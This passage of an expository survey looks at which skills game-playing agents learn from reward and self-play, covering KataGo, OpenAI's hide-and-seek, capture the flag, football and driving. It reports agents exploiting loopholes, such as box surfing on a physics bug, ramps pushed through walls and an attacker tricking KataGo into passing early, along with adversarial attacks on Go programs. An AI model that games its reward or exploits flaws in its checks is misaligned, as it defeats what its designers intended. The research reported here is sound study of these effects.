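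KataGo also has extra training targets. Besides the winner, the network predicts the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game. For the ownership prediction, training reduces

−w Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p),

where o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l and 0 if not (or 0.5 if the players share it), ô is the network's prediction, and w sets how much this target counts. Suppose the network gives Black a 90% chance of owning each of 40 points in a corner, but Black's group there dies and White takes them all. Each of the 40 points then adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum before weighting, while correctly predicted points add very little. The error shows the network which part of the board it misjudged. The result alone would show only that Black lost.

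Wu measured the effect of these additions in training runs of about two days. KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets, and about 1.55 times as much without the hand-made inputs and two minor rules about passing. Each run left out only one kind of help, so the run without ladder inputs still had the ownership targets. The ratings also do not show whether that run learned to read ladders.

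These additions make KataGo poor evidence for concepts learned from the result of the game alone. Its network receives information about ladders as an input, so finding ladders represented there would not show that it had learned the concept from self-play. Predicting ownership is close to predicting life and death, since a network that predicts White will own the points under Black's stones is in effect predicting that those stones will die. The ownership labels come from KataGo's own games, so no human told it which groups live, but a person chose to train it to predict ownership. AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo are better evidence, and ladders are among the things they learned late or incompletely.

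### A novice that beats KataGo

Even with this help, KataGo badly misjudged one kind of group. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent's network started from random weights. Like KataGo, the opponent learned by AlphaZero's method, but it trained on games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

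The first such opponent found a trick with the rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while it could still change the result, and then trained another opponent. The new one used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and found a different weakness:

1. It makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
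2. It surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the ring's liberties and captures it before KataGo defends.

KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. With one million simulations the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it won 72% of 50. That difference is only five games and could be chance. At ten million simulations, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

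The attacker is otherwise a weak player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that it exploits a specific weakness rather than playing better Go. The attack is still a sub-skill learned from reward, since nobody told the attacker to build rings. Simple hand-written attacks, such as playing around the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, rarely worked against the version of KataGo with the passing rule.

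Search corrects some of these misjudgements. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier attacker and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained attacker set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million simulations, the fatal mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 when KataGo used less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, even a billion did not find a winning move. Search can detect the danger once it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, but until then it depends on the network's judgement.

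The weakness isn't specific to KataGo. Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker was also using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Both programs follow AlphaZero's method without KataGo's ownership targets, so those targets didn't cause the weakness.

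The human replication is more convincing. A Go expert among the researchers studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs. People can therefore learn the attack as a general strategy, and the failure does not depend on one exact arrangement of stones.

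### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even though the network used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won nearly half its games with a slightly different ring.

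Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the second defence, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. During each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker, a far larger share than in its official training.

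| Version of KataGo attacked | Simulations per move | Wins for the ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, newer attack positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The table's rows after the first show attackers that had trained further against defended versions of KataGo. The defences made attacks less reliable against extensive search. But the attacker that won 42% of its games had used only about a quarter as much computation as the defended KataGo. A separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much and won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 simulations.

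The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to professional strength, but ring attacks still beat it. The local steps of a convolutional network therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, though they might still explain the trouble with ladders, which this experiment did not test. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play another likely cause, because a program that trains only against opponents that share its habits may never learn that a habit is bad.

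The way reward works in self-play makes this plausible. Suppose that a vulnerable ring appears in one game in 10,000, and that the opponent, which misjudges rings in the same way, captures it in only 1% of those games. In 20 million games, the program would lose a ring 20 times. If neither player recognises the danger, the mistake has almost no effect on reward, much as filling dead cells had none for the Hex agent. In theory, idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit such a mistake, but KataGo is evidently far from one. The rarity of rings in the training games could also produce the weakness without self-play, as may have happened with ladders in Darkforest. Training a network on human games and testing it on rings would help to separate the two causes.

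### A concept with a gap, or a shortcut?

KataGo's network may compute whether a group is alive and get the answer wrong for an unusual shape, or it may compute something else that usually matches whether the group is alive. For example, it might estimate safety by passing a count of liberties and eyes from stone to stone. This could work well along a line of stones, but around a ring the count could return to its starting point and include the same liberties twice. This shortcut is only a hypothesis, and the transformer's failure is some evidence against it, because a transformer has less need to pass information step by step.

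The failure is narrow, which favours the first possibility. KataGo judges life and death well enough to beat professionals, and most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found use rings. One that does not use rings won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations. In it, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it would need to recapture one, but the rule against repeating a position forbids this. KataGo's inputs mark the moves that this rule makes illegal, so a program can receive a relevant fact and still fail to use it properly.

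The failed repairs suggest that KataGo relies on a shortcut. The successful attacks vary the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences slight and the defences about equally easy, but a network that has learned to resist one version can lose to the next. If KataGo had a general concept of a living group with a single flaw, training on some rings should have corrected it for most others. Nine rounds of such training did not, so KataGo seems to use a collection of narrower rules, at least for rings.

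Tseng and colleagues go further and say that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes at all. An earlier measurement by Wang and colleagues complicates this. They compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. A few groups of activations differed clearly in layer 26 but not in the layer before. Training against ring attacks changed the same activations in a similar way. These activations therefore respond to the closed ring, but the comparison does not show what they represent or whether they cause the misjudgement.

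Activation patching could test this. Researchers could copy those activations from the open position into the closed one and see whether KataGo starts to defend the ring. If it did, the later layers would be able to use a correct judgement of safety, and the error would come from how earlier layers compute it. Repeating the experiment with ordinary groups would show whether the same activations also encode those groups' safety, as they should if KataGo has one general concept of safety.

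A second test would use positions without rings. If the program's gap is limited to rings, it should make no unusual errors there, but if it relies on a shortcut, it should make errors wherever the shortcut disagrees with life and death. To test whether the shortcut is counting liberties, researchers could construct groups with many liberties but no way to live, and groups with few liberties that are safe. They would need to know the right answers for certain, which is difficult if the best program available for checking them has the same weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that solve such problems exactly, which could provide those answers. It still lists ladders and adversarial attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained by AlphaZero's method, and proposes using exact solutions to evaluate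 and interpret those programs.

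## Hide-and-seek: tool use and whether it transfers

KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that self-play can produce narrow rules that fail in unfamiliar situations. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), tests more directly how far a learned sub-skill transfers. Agents playing simulated hide-and-seek learned to build shelters and climb ramps, and the researchers then gave them new tasks in which such abilities might help.

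### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and rooms and walls whose layout changes from game to game. At each time step, an agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward.

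In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes, ramps or locks.

This reward comes far more often than the single result of a chess game. If a box happens to block the seekers' view for ten steps, ten rewards of −1 become +1 and the hiders gain 20 points. Accidental cover raises the hiders' reward immediately, and training makes such cover more likely. Using a ramp is harder to discover by chance, because a seeker has to drag the ramp to a wall, climb it and jump before the reward changes.

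### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues observed six strategies, which appeared in this order:

1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders build shelters. During the preparation phase they push boxes together or against walls and lock them, so the seekers can no longer reach them by running.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump inside.
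4. About 10 million games later, hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because an agent can push itself along even when it is off the ground, and a box that it is holding moves with it.
6. Hiders respond by also locking the boxes they do not need.

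Each strategy becomes worth learning only once the other side has adopted the one before it. Suppose a shelter keeps the hiders out of sight for all 144 steps, so the seekers score −144. A seeker that climbs in after 60 steps and keeps the hiders in view for the other 84 raises the score to +24. Before there were shelters, the same climb would have gained little, because the seekers could run after the hiders. Similarly, hiders gain nothing from using preparation time to lock a ramp until seekers know how to use one. When learners create harder and harder problems for each other as they adapt, researchers call the sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

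Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had already argued in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that opponents can make a simple environment demanding. Their simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies competed at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and other contests, and learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents. The winner got +1,000 and the loser −1,000, with no separate reward for tackles or feints. But a body that cannot stand almost never wins by chance, so for the first 10–15% of training the researchers also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward. They gave goalkeepers an extra 500 points for touching the ball while making a save and another 500 for still standing at the end, because this produced more realistic defending. The hide-and-seek agents needed no such extra rewards, partly because they are spheres that can move from the start.

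### How robust the sequence is

To track the stages, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many of them the agents had locked, at different points in the game. Box movement and locking during the preparation phase rose when hiders began to build, and ramp movement during the main phase rose when seekers began to climb. Reward would have been a poor guide to the stages, since the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against surfing. This was probably because one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box.

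These statistics do not show why an agent moved something, or even in which direction, so the researchers also had to watch the games. The timing of a movement can show which team was responsible, however. *AutoDIME* (2022), a later study of a simpler version of the game, detected ramp defence by measuring ramp movement during the preparation phase, when only the hiders can move.

The evidence for teamwork is less clear. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, which Baker and colleagues attribute to a division of labour. But extra hiders would lock more boxes even if each ignored the others. In one recorded game, a hider fetched the ramp while its partner dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over, which looks more like coordination but is only a single example.

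All three training runs behind the main result went through the six stages. Later studies have found the first four stages in the simpler version, which has one room in a corner of the play area. *AutoDIME* shows them in a single run, in which a "teacher" program chose the starting conditions. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports them with two hiders and one seeker.

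The sequence also depended on how much play went into each update of the network. The default was 64,000 fragments of ten steps each, and with that setting the agents reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. With 32,000 fragments they needed only slightly more games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached it. A plausible reason is that a small sample contains too few successful uses of a ramp to distinguish them from luck.

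Baker and colleagues also varied how much the world changed from game to game. The table gives five of their seven settings.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
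| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* concludes that randomness helps agents discover tools. However, every setting in its table with fewer than six stages also had no walls, so the lack of walls may explain the missing stages. Walls make shelters easier to discover, since a hider in a room may need only one or two boxes to close it. The simpler version of the environment also suggests that walls matter, because it has fixed interior walls and little randomness but still produces four stages. In two of the settings without walls, each with one hider and one seeker, the hider ran away and carried boxes as movable shields.

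### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use objects without opponents if they were rewarded for exploring. They trained separate agents with a reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met a situation. The reward falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth, so the agent does best by seeking new situations.

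The agents' behaviour depended on what counted as a situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, the agents moved around a lot and pushed boxes often. When the boxes' rotation and speed also counted, or everything the agents observed, they moved the boxes much less, because there were so many possible situations that almost anything they did led to a new one. A more sophisticated curiosity reward, which measures how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed random network, did slightly better on the full observations. Even the agents that moved boxes most did so in a way OpenAI described as seemingly undirected, whereas hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

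This is good evidence that opponents gave the agents a reason to use objects and that novelty did not. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader claim that competition may scale better to complex worlds, because they compared movement in only one world and judged by eye which behaviour was relevant to humans. They also point out that curiosity requires someone to choose the interesting features by hand, which hide-and-seek avoids, though its designers had to make many other choices.

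### What the designers supplied

Each agent received the position and velocity of everything in view, and the size of any boxes, so it did not have to discover objects. The network processed all boxes with one set of weights and all ramps with another, so it treated them as different kinds of object from the start. The agents still had to learn what ramps could be used for. During training, the value function received information about everything in the world, including what was hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

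The environment also supplied locking, a single action that fixes an object so that the other team cannot move it. Giving each agent its own locks instead of sharing them within a team could drastically increase the training required, and so could changing the minimum number of long boxes. But one result suggests that ramp defence does not depend on locking ramps. In the simpler version, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps, hiders kept the ramp from seekers by pulling it into their room before closing the doors.

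*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that early versions of the hide-and-seek world had no boundary. Hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. To stop this, the developers added walls around the play area and the penalty for leaving it. The agents had therefore already found a way to stay hidden with a tool, and the longer sequence of strategies appeared only after the developers ruled it out.

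Glukhov's objection that the designer's constraints explain much of what is learned applies more strongly here than in chess. Hide-and-seek's designers could change the rules until the behaviour became interesting, whereas the rules of chess existed long before anyone trained a program on them. The hide-and-seek world also offers few useful things to learn besides building and climbing, because its movable objects are blocks that obstruct and ramps that lead over them.

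Box surfing is the best evidence against explaining everything this way. The designers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and OpenAI says it did not know that its environment supported some of the strategies. The game was meant to resemble real physics, and Baker and colleagues list surfing among the inaccuracies that agents exploited. Hiders also pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. These behaviours show that reward and competition can produce sub-skills that nobody planned, but also that the skills fit this particular simulator.

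A variant of the game produced a similar result without a physics error. Seekers gained points for collecting food and hiders lost the same number, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and box them in. The researchers had supplied the boxes and the preparation phase, but they had not anticipated this plan at all.

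### Five transfer tests

If hide-and-seek taught the agents a general skill of moving and arranging objects, they should learn related tasks faster than agents that start from scratch. Baker and colleagues built five such single-agent tasks in the same simulated world and compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained on curiosity and with untrained agents.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Effect of training on hide-and-seek |
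|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training on curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
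| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final reward as an untrained agent, but slightly slower learning |

The results are averages over three runs, or six for construction from blueprint, where results varied more. OpenAI acknowledges that pretraining did not drastically improve final performance or learning speed. The shelter result is the most surprising, since building shelters was the agents' most conspicuous skill.

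Unlike in hide-and-seek, the agent in that test has to build around a cylinder in a room with no seekers or interior walls. The reward is also different. At every step the agent loses a little for each of 100 lines of sight from the room's edge that still reaches the cylinder. With this shaped reward, even an untrained agent gets feedback on whether a box has helped, so pretraining has less to add.

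For object counting, the researchers kept the agent's network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its memory. This probe tests whether the number of hidden boxes can be read from the network, whereas the other four tests check whether the agent can reuse what it learned.

In a simpler test, Baker and colleagues changed the numbers of players and objects without training the agents further. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' behaviour therefore carries over to somewhat larger versions of the same game.

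### Why so little carried over

Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills are entangled, meaning the network does not store an ability, such as placing a box, separately from the situations in which it learned that ability. They think the agents did better on three of the tasks because they reused learned features, such as useful representations of objects, and that doing better on the other two would have required reusing skills.

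They partly test this by repeating the five tasks with agents from each of the six stages. If skill with tools had helped, agents from the later stages should have been better at the two building tasks, but agents from the first stage, which could only chase and run, did about as well. The advantage in construction from blueprint therefore probably did not come from knowing how to build, which fits the first half of the explanation.

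On lock and return, by contrast, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. Something learned later in training carried over, most likely memory for places. But agents from later stages had also trained for longer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new strategies and how much from extra practice at navigation. Agents trained for equally long in a world without boxes or ramps would be a suitable control.

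In object counting, by contrast, first-stage agents did much better than all the others, including the curiosity-trained ones, and the ability then disappeared. This may be because keeping track of moving things that have gone behind a wall helps in the chasing stage but matters less once the hiders sit in a locked shelter. If so, the agents learned an intermediate concept through self-play and lost it when it stopped affecting the reward. The researchers do not test this explanation, and they suspect that counting has little to do with skill at moving objects. Among the curiosity-trained agents, too, those that were better at handling objects were worse at counting.

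The second half of the explanation remains untested. The agents would get the same disappointing scores whether they had a general ability to place boxes that further training cannot easily draw on, or had only ever learned habits for particular arrangements of rooms and boxes.

The test procedure may also have contributed. Before each test, the researchers reset the policy's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into movements. An agent that knew how to drag a box to a chosen spot would have had to relearn the final step, but would have kept its features for recognising boxes. The test therefore put skills at a greater disadvantage than features. Rerunning the building tasks with the last layer intact would show how much the reset affected the results.

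### Skills that people can reuse

If entanglement is the obstacle, forcing an agent to keep its skills separate should make them easier to reuse. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, where simulated robots learned sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing by playing against earlier versions of themselves. Each robot has two policies. The upper policy observes the whole game and picks one of five or six numbered skills, which it keeps for ten steps. The lower policy receives that number and the state of the robot's own body, and moves the joints.

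Both policies receive the reward from the game. The lower policy also receives log q multiplied by a small weight, where q is the probability that a separate network assigns to the correct skill number based only on the robot's body. Log q is about −1.6 when q is 0.2 and about −0.1 when q is 0.9, so the lower policy earns more reward when its skills look different from each other.

After training, a person takes over from the upper policy and selects skills with buttons. Five people, including two of the study's authors, steered the sumo robot through a maze, used it to push a cube, and steered the boxing robot through another maze. After at most five minutes' practice, they succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task, although the training games had no walls or loose objects and used a different physics simulator.

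These movements are clearly reusable by the standard of the transfer tests. But the people did the planning for the robots, while the hide-and-seek agents had to plan for themselves, and walking and turning are useful in more situations than building a fort. The robots' games also had shaped rewards, such as rewards for approaching an opponent and pushing it towards the edge. The result is consistent with Baker and colleagues' diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, because no one tried the same tasks with robots trained without separate skills. Rho and colleagues add that a robot can learn only the skills its game requires, so boxing is unlikely to teach it to handle small objects.

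### Agents that already know what a ramp is

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) revisits hide-and-seek with agents built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned about ramps and walls from human data. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker searches it. The agents see images from their own viewpoint instead of lists of object positions, and they act by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviews what it did and writes lessons into a "playbook" for the next round.

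Hiders blocked an entrance with a panel by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by the tenth (at most 50 games). The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. Chi and colleagues call this a substantial gain in learning efficiency in their abstract, but later say the numbers are not directly comparable because their agents did not start from nothing. Their agents also improved through written notes, whereas the 2019 agents improved through changes to their networks driven by reward.

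AgentGarten therefore cannot show that competition produces the idea of using a ramp, but it does help separate that idea from the ability to carry it out. In one game, a seeker climbed a ramp, jumped and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. A model that knows what ramps are for still has to find out where to put one. The 2019 agents had to learn both from the same reward, and we can't tell from their scores how much of the training went into each.

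Shelter building also appeared before ramp use in both experiments, even though the learners were very different. That would make sense if the game itself largely determines the order, since a ramp is of little use until something blocks the way. However, Chi and colleagues describe a single recorded run. They also kept a separate playbook for each simulated world, so they did not test whether lessons from hide-and-seek help anywhere else.

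## Capture the flag, football and driving: what the reward already specified

The hide-and-seek agents got no reward for touching a ramp, so whatever they did with one was a means to hiding or finding. In harder games, rewarding only the objective is often not enough. A beginner at a five-minute team game, for example, rarely learns much from the final result alone. Designers of these games usually add shaped reward for intermediate steps, so whether a skill counts as unrewarded depends on which steps they chose to reward.

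### How shaping changes the question

Suppose a game gives +1 for a win, and the designer adds 0.1 whenever a player picks up the opponents' flag. A player that learns to pick up flags hasn't discovered that skill on its own, since the bonus directly rewards it. The bonus can also distract the player from winning, because picking up the flag and dropping it ten times earns as much as a victory.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid the distraction. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), and adds

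γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the game moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is 0.1 while the player holds the flag and 0 otherwise, then without discounting a pick-up earns 0.1 and a drop costs 0.1. Repeating the two earns nothing, and the policies that were best before the change remain best. But the designer has still told the learner that holding the flag is good.

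A skill can also have no reward of its own but follow almost directly from a listed reward or penalty. For example, if an agent loses reward whenever the opponents capture its flag, guarding the flag is an obvious response.

### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. *Science* published the work in 2019. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes from game to game. A player scores by carrying the flag from the opponents' base to their own, where their team's flag must be safe. Tagged players drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to their base.

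Each agent saw only an 84 × 84 colour image from its own viewpoint and chose an action 15 times a second. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games, as each other's teammates and opponents. In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

The game registers 13 kinds of event. By default it awards 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, and 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag. It awards 1 point each for picking up the opponents' flag, returning one's own, and tagging any other opponent. The other seven events, such as being tagged, earn no points.

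Jaderberg and colleagues replaced these points with weights that evolved separately for each agent. During play, an agent learned to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the event at step t and w gives that event's weight. A slower process selected the weights by how often agents won. Weaker agents copied the network and weights of stronger ones, then sometimes raised or lowered a weight by 20%. Early in training, agents gave a large weight to picking up the flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

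The designers therefore did not set the weights by hand, but they did choose the 13 events and decide whether each was good or bad. Every helpful event started with a positive weight and every harmful one with a negative weight. Changes of 20% cannot reverse a weight's sign, so no agent had to discover that losing a flag is bad. The researchers write that the agents learned from "single bits of feedback about game outcomes", which describes the slower process but not the rewards during play.

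An agent trained by ordinary self-play with no reward except the result learned nothing, while one trained with the default points became competent but stayed below strong humans. The failure without points counts against the strong reading of "reward is enough", though the training settings may have contributed to it. With the published discount of 0.99 per step, a reward one minute away counts for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1/8,500, of its value, so the final result could hardly affect the early moves. The agent also lacked the population training and more elaborate memory that the best agents had. The experiment shows that this learner needed intermediate rewards, but a different learner might not.

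### What the agents represented

To find out what the best agents had learned about the game, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five moments in the past, present and future, which gave 200 features, and trained a linear probe for each feature. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50%. For whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% on the best agent and 70% on one trained by self-play with the default points.

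Knowledge of the agent's own base appeared first, followed by knowledge of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag. Features about tagging and teammates came later. Some features also became concentrated in single neurons. After 45,000 games, information about whether a teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron was active only when a teammate held it. The researchers called a neuron distinctly selective if a single threshold on its activity identified a feature with more than 97% accuracy. The best agent had four such neurons. Accuracy is a lenient measure for rare situations, since always answering "no" is 97% accurate for something that happens 3% of the time.

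Jaderberg and colleagues attribute these concepts purely to training by reinforcement learning. The agents' knowledge about flags has two other, more ordinary explanations. The image includes a display of each flag's status, and a neuron that tracked whether an opponent held the flag was at times sensitive to that display. The agents were also trained to predict upcoming rewards, many of which depended on flags, and this directly encourages a network to represent who holds the flag.

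Whether a teammate was recently in view is a better candidate for an unrewarded concept, because no event on the list depends on it. But the evidence shows only that such features can be read from neural activity, because the researchers did not report changing any neuron's activity.

### Following, waiting and defending

To identify behaviours without naming them beforehand, the researchers cut games into two-second clips. They described each moment with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was visible, and a program sorted the clips into 32 clusters. People then watched and named the clusters. The method can find unexpected combinations, but only of the facts the researchers selected.

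One cluster was waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Agents got no reward for standing there, but they could soon get one for the next pick-up. This required anticipating the flag's return, and the behaviour appeared only in agents whose memory worked at two speeds. Another cluster, following a teammate, became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. It was the behaviour least directly tied to any listed event, but the agents evidently found something better. Defending the home base became more common late in training as the penalty for conceding a capture grew, which gave agents a fairly direct incentive to learn it.

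The researchers also tested the agents on a version without opponents, in which two teammates only fetch flags. Without further training, the best agents collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained specifically on fetching and 9 for those trained by self-play with the default points. Far more skill transferred here than from hide-and-seek to its building tasks. But fetching is part of capture the flag, and the maps and controls were of the same kinds, so the agents were reusing a skill in a simpler version of the game they knew.

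### Football with human movements and drills

Agents with humanoid bodies need more help to learn. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated players in stages before letting them play two against two. The players first learned to run and turn by imitating motion-capture recordings of people. They then practised following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a given place, with a separate reward for each drill. In the matches, the main reward was for goals.

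The players learned to coordinate by playing matches. Early on, both teammates tended to chase the ball, but later they spread out and passed more. Liu and colleagues measured this by counting passes, recording how the teammates divided the work, and using a method from sports analytics to estimate the scoring chances that passes created. They also changed one part of a situation, such as a teammate's position, and measured how much the player's choice of movement changed. This tests whether the player responds to its teammate, which counting passes cannot establish.

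Part of passing had already been rewarded, because the drills taught the players to kick the ball to a chosen place. They still had to learn when to do so and where their teammate would be.

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja and colleagues taught small real robots to play one-against-one football without using human movement data. They first trained two policies in simulation, one to get up from the ground and the other to score against an untrained opponent. The scoring policy had shaped rewards, including one for moving towards the ball. A final policy learned from both while it played against earlier versions of itself. On the real robots, it got up in 63% less time than a scripted controller.

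The robots also learned to block shots and anticipate where the ball would go, without a drill for either. The evidence comes largely from watching play, so it is less exact than the timings. Anticipation is also hard to distinguish from a quick reaction to the ball's current speed and direction, since both would take a robot to much the same place.

### Gigaflow: driving by self-play

In driving, the agents have separate destinations and mostly benefit from staying out of each other's way. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to control every road user in a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, the agents covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving.

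The paper calls its reward minimalistic. Its formula has these terms:

- Goals: +1 for reaching each waypoint and the destination, where the agent must also slow down.
- Collisions: −(α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), with α between 0 and 3.
- Leaving the road: a penalty between 0 and 3.
- Comfort: a penalty of up to 0.1 for each limit on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) that the agent exceeds.
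- Lane direction: a small reward for pointing along the lane and a penalty for pointing against it.
- Lane position: a reward for staying near a preferred line close to the lane's centre.
- Progress: a small reward for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 metres per second.
- Reversing: a small penalty.
- Red lights: a penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing the stop line.
- Time: a tiny penalty at each step, except when the vehicle is standing still.

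Most weights vary from agent to agent, and each agent has access to its own but not the others'. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second ranges from 1 point for the most reckless agent to 4 for the most cautious. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point. This variety produces different driving styles. The researchers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and made up to 10% brake at random, so that the rest would learn to drive defensively.

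They then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on their data. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

nuPlan and Waymax use recorded human traffic to set up their scenes, but simple rules control the other cars once a scene begins, and each scene lasts at most 14 seconds. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one. A separate benchmark for realism gave the policy 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human behaviour and 0.50 for a policy that never moves. The policy drives well without human examples, then, but is less clearly human-like. It also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in Gigaflow itself, but there every other driver was a cautious copy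 of the same policy.

### The manoeuvres called emergent

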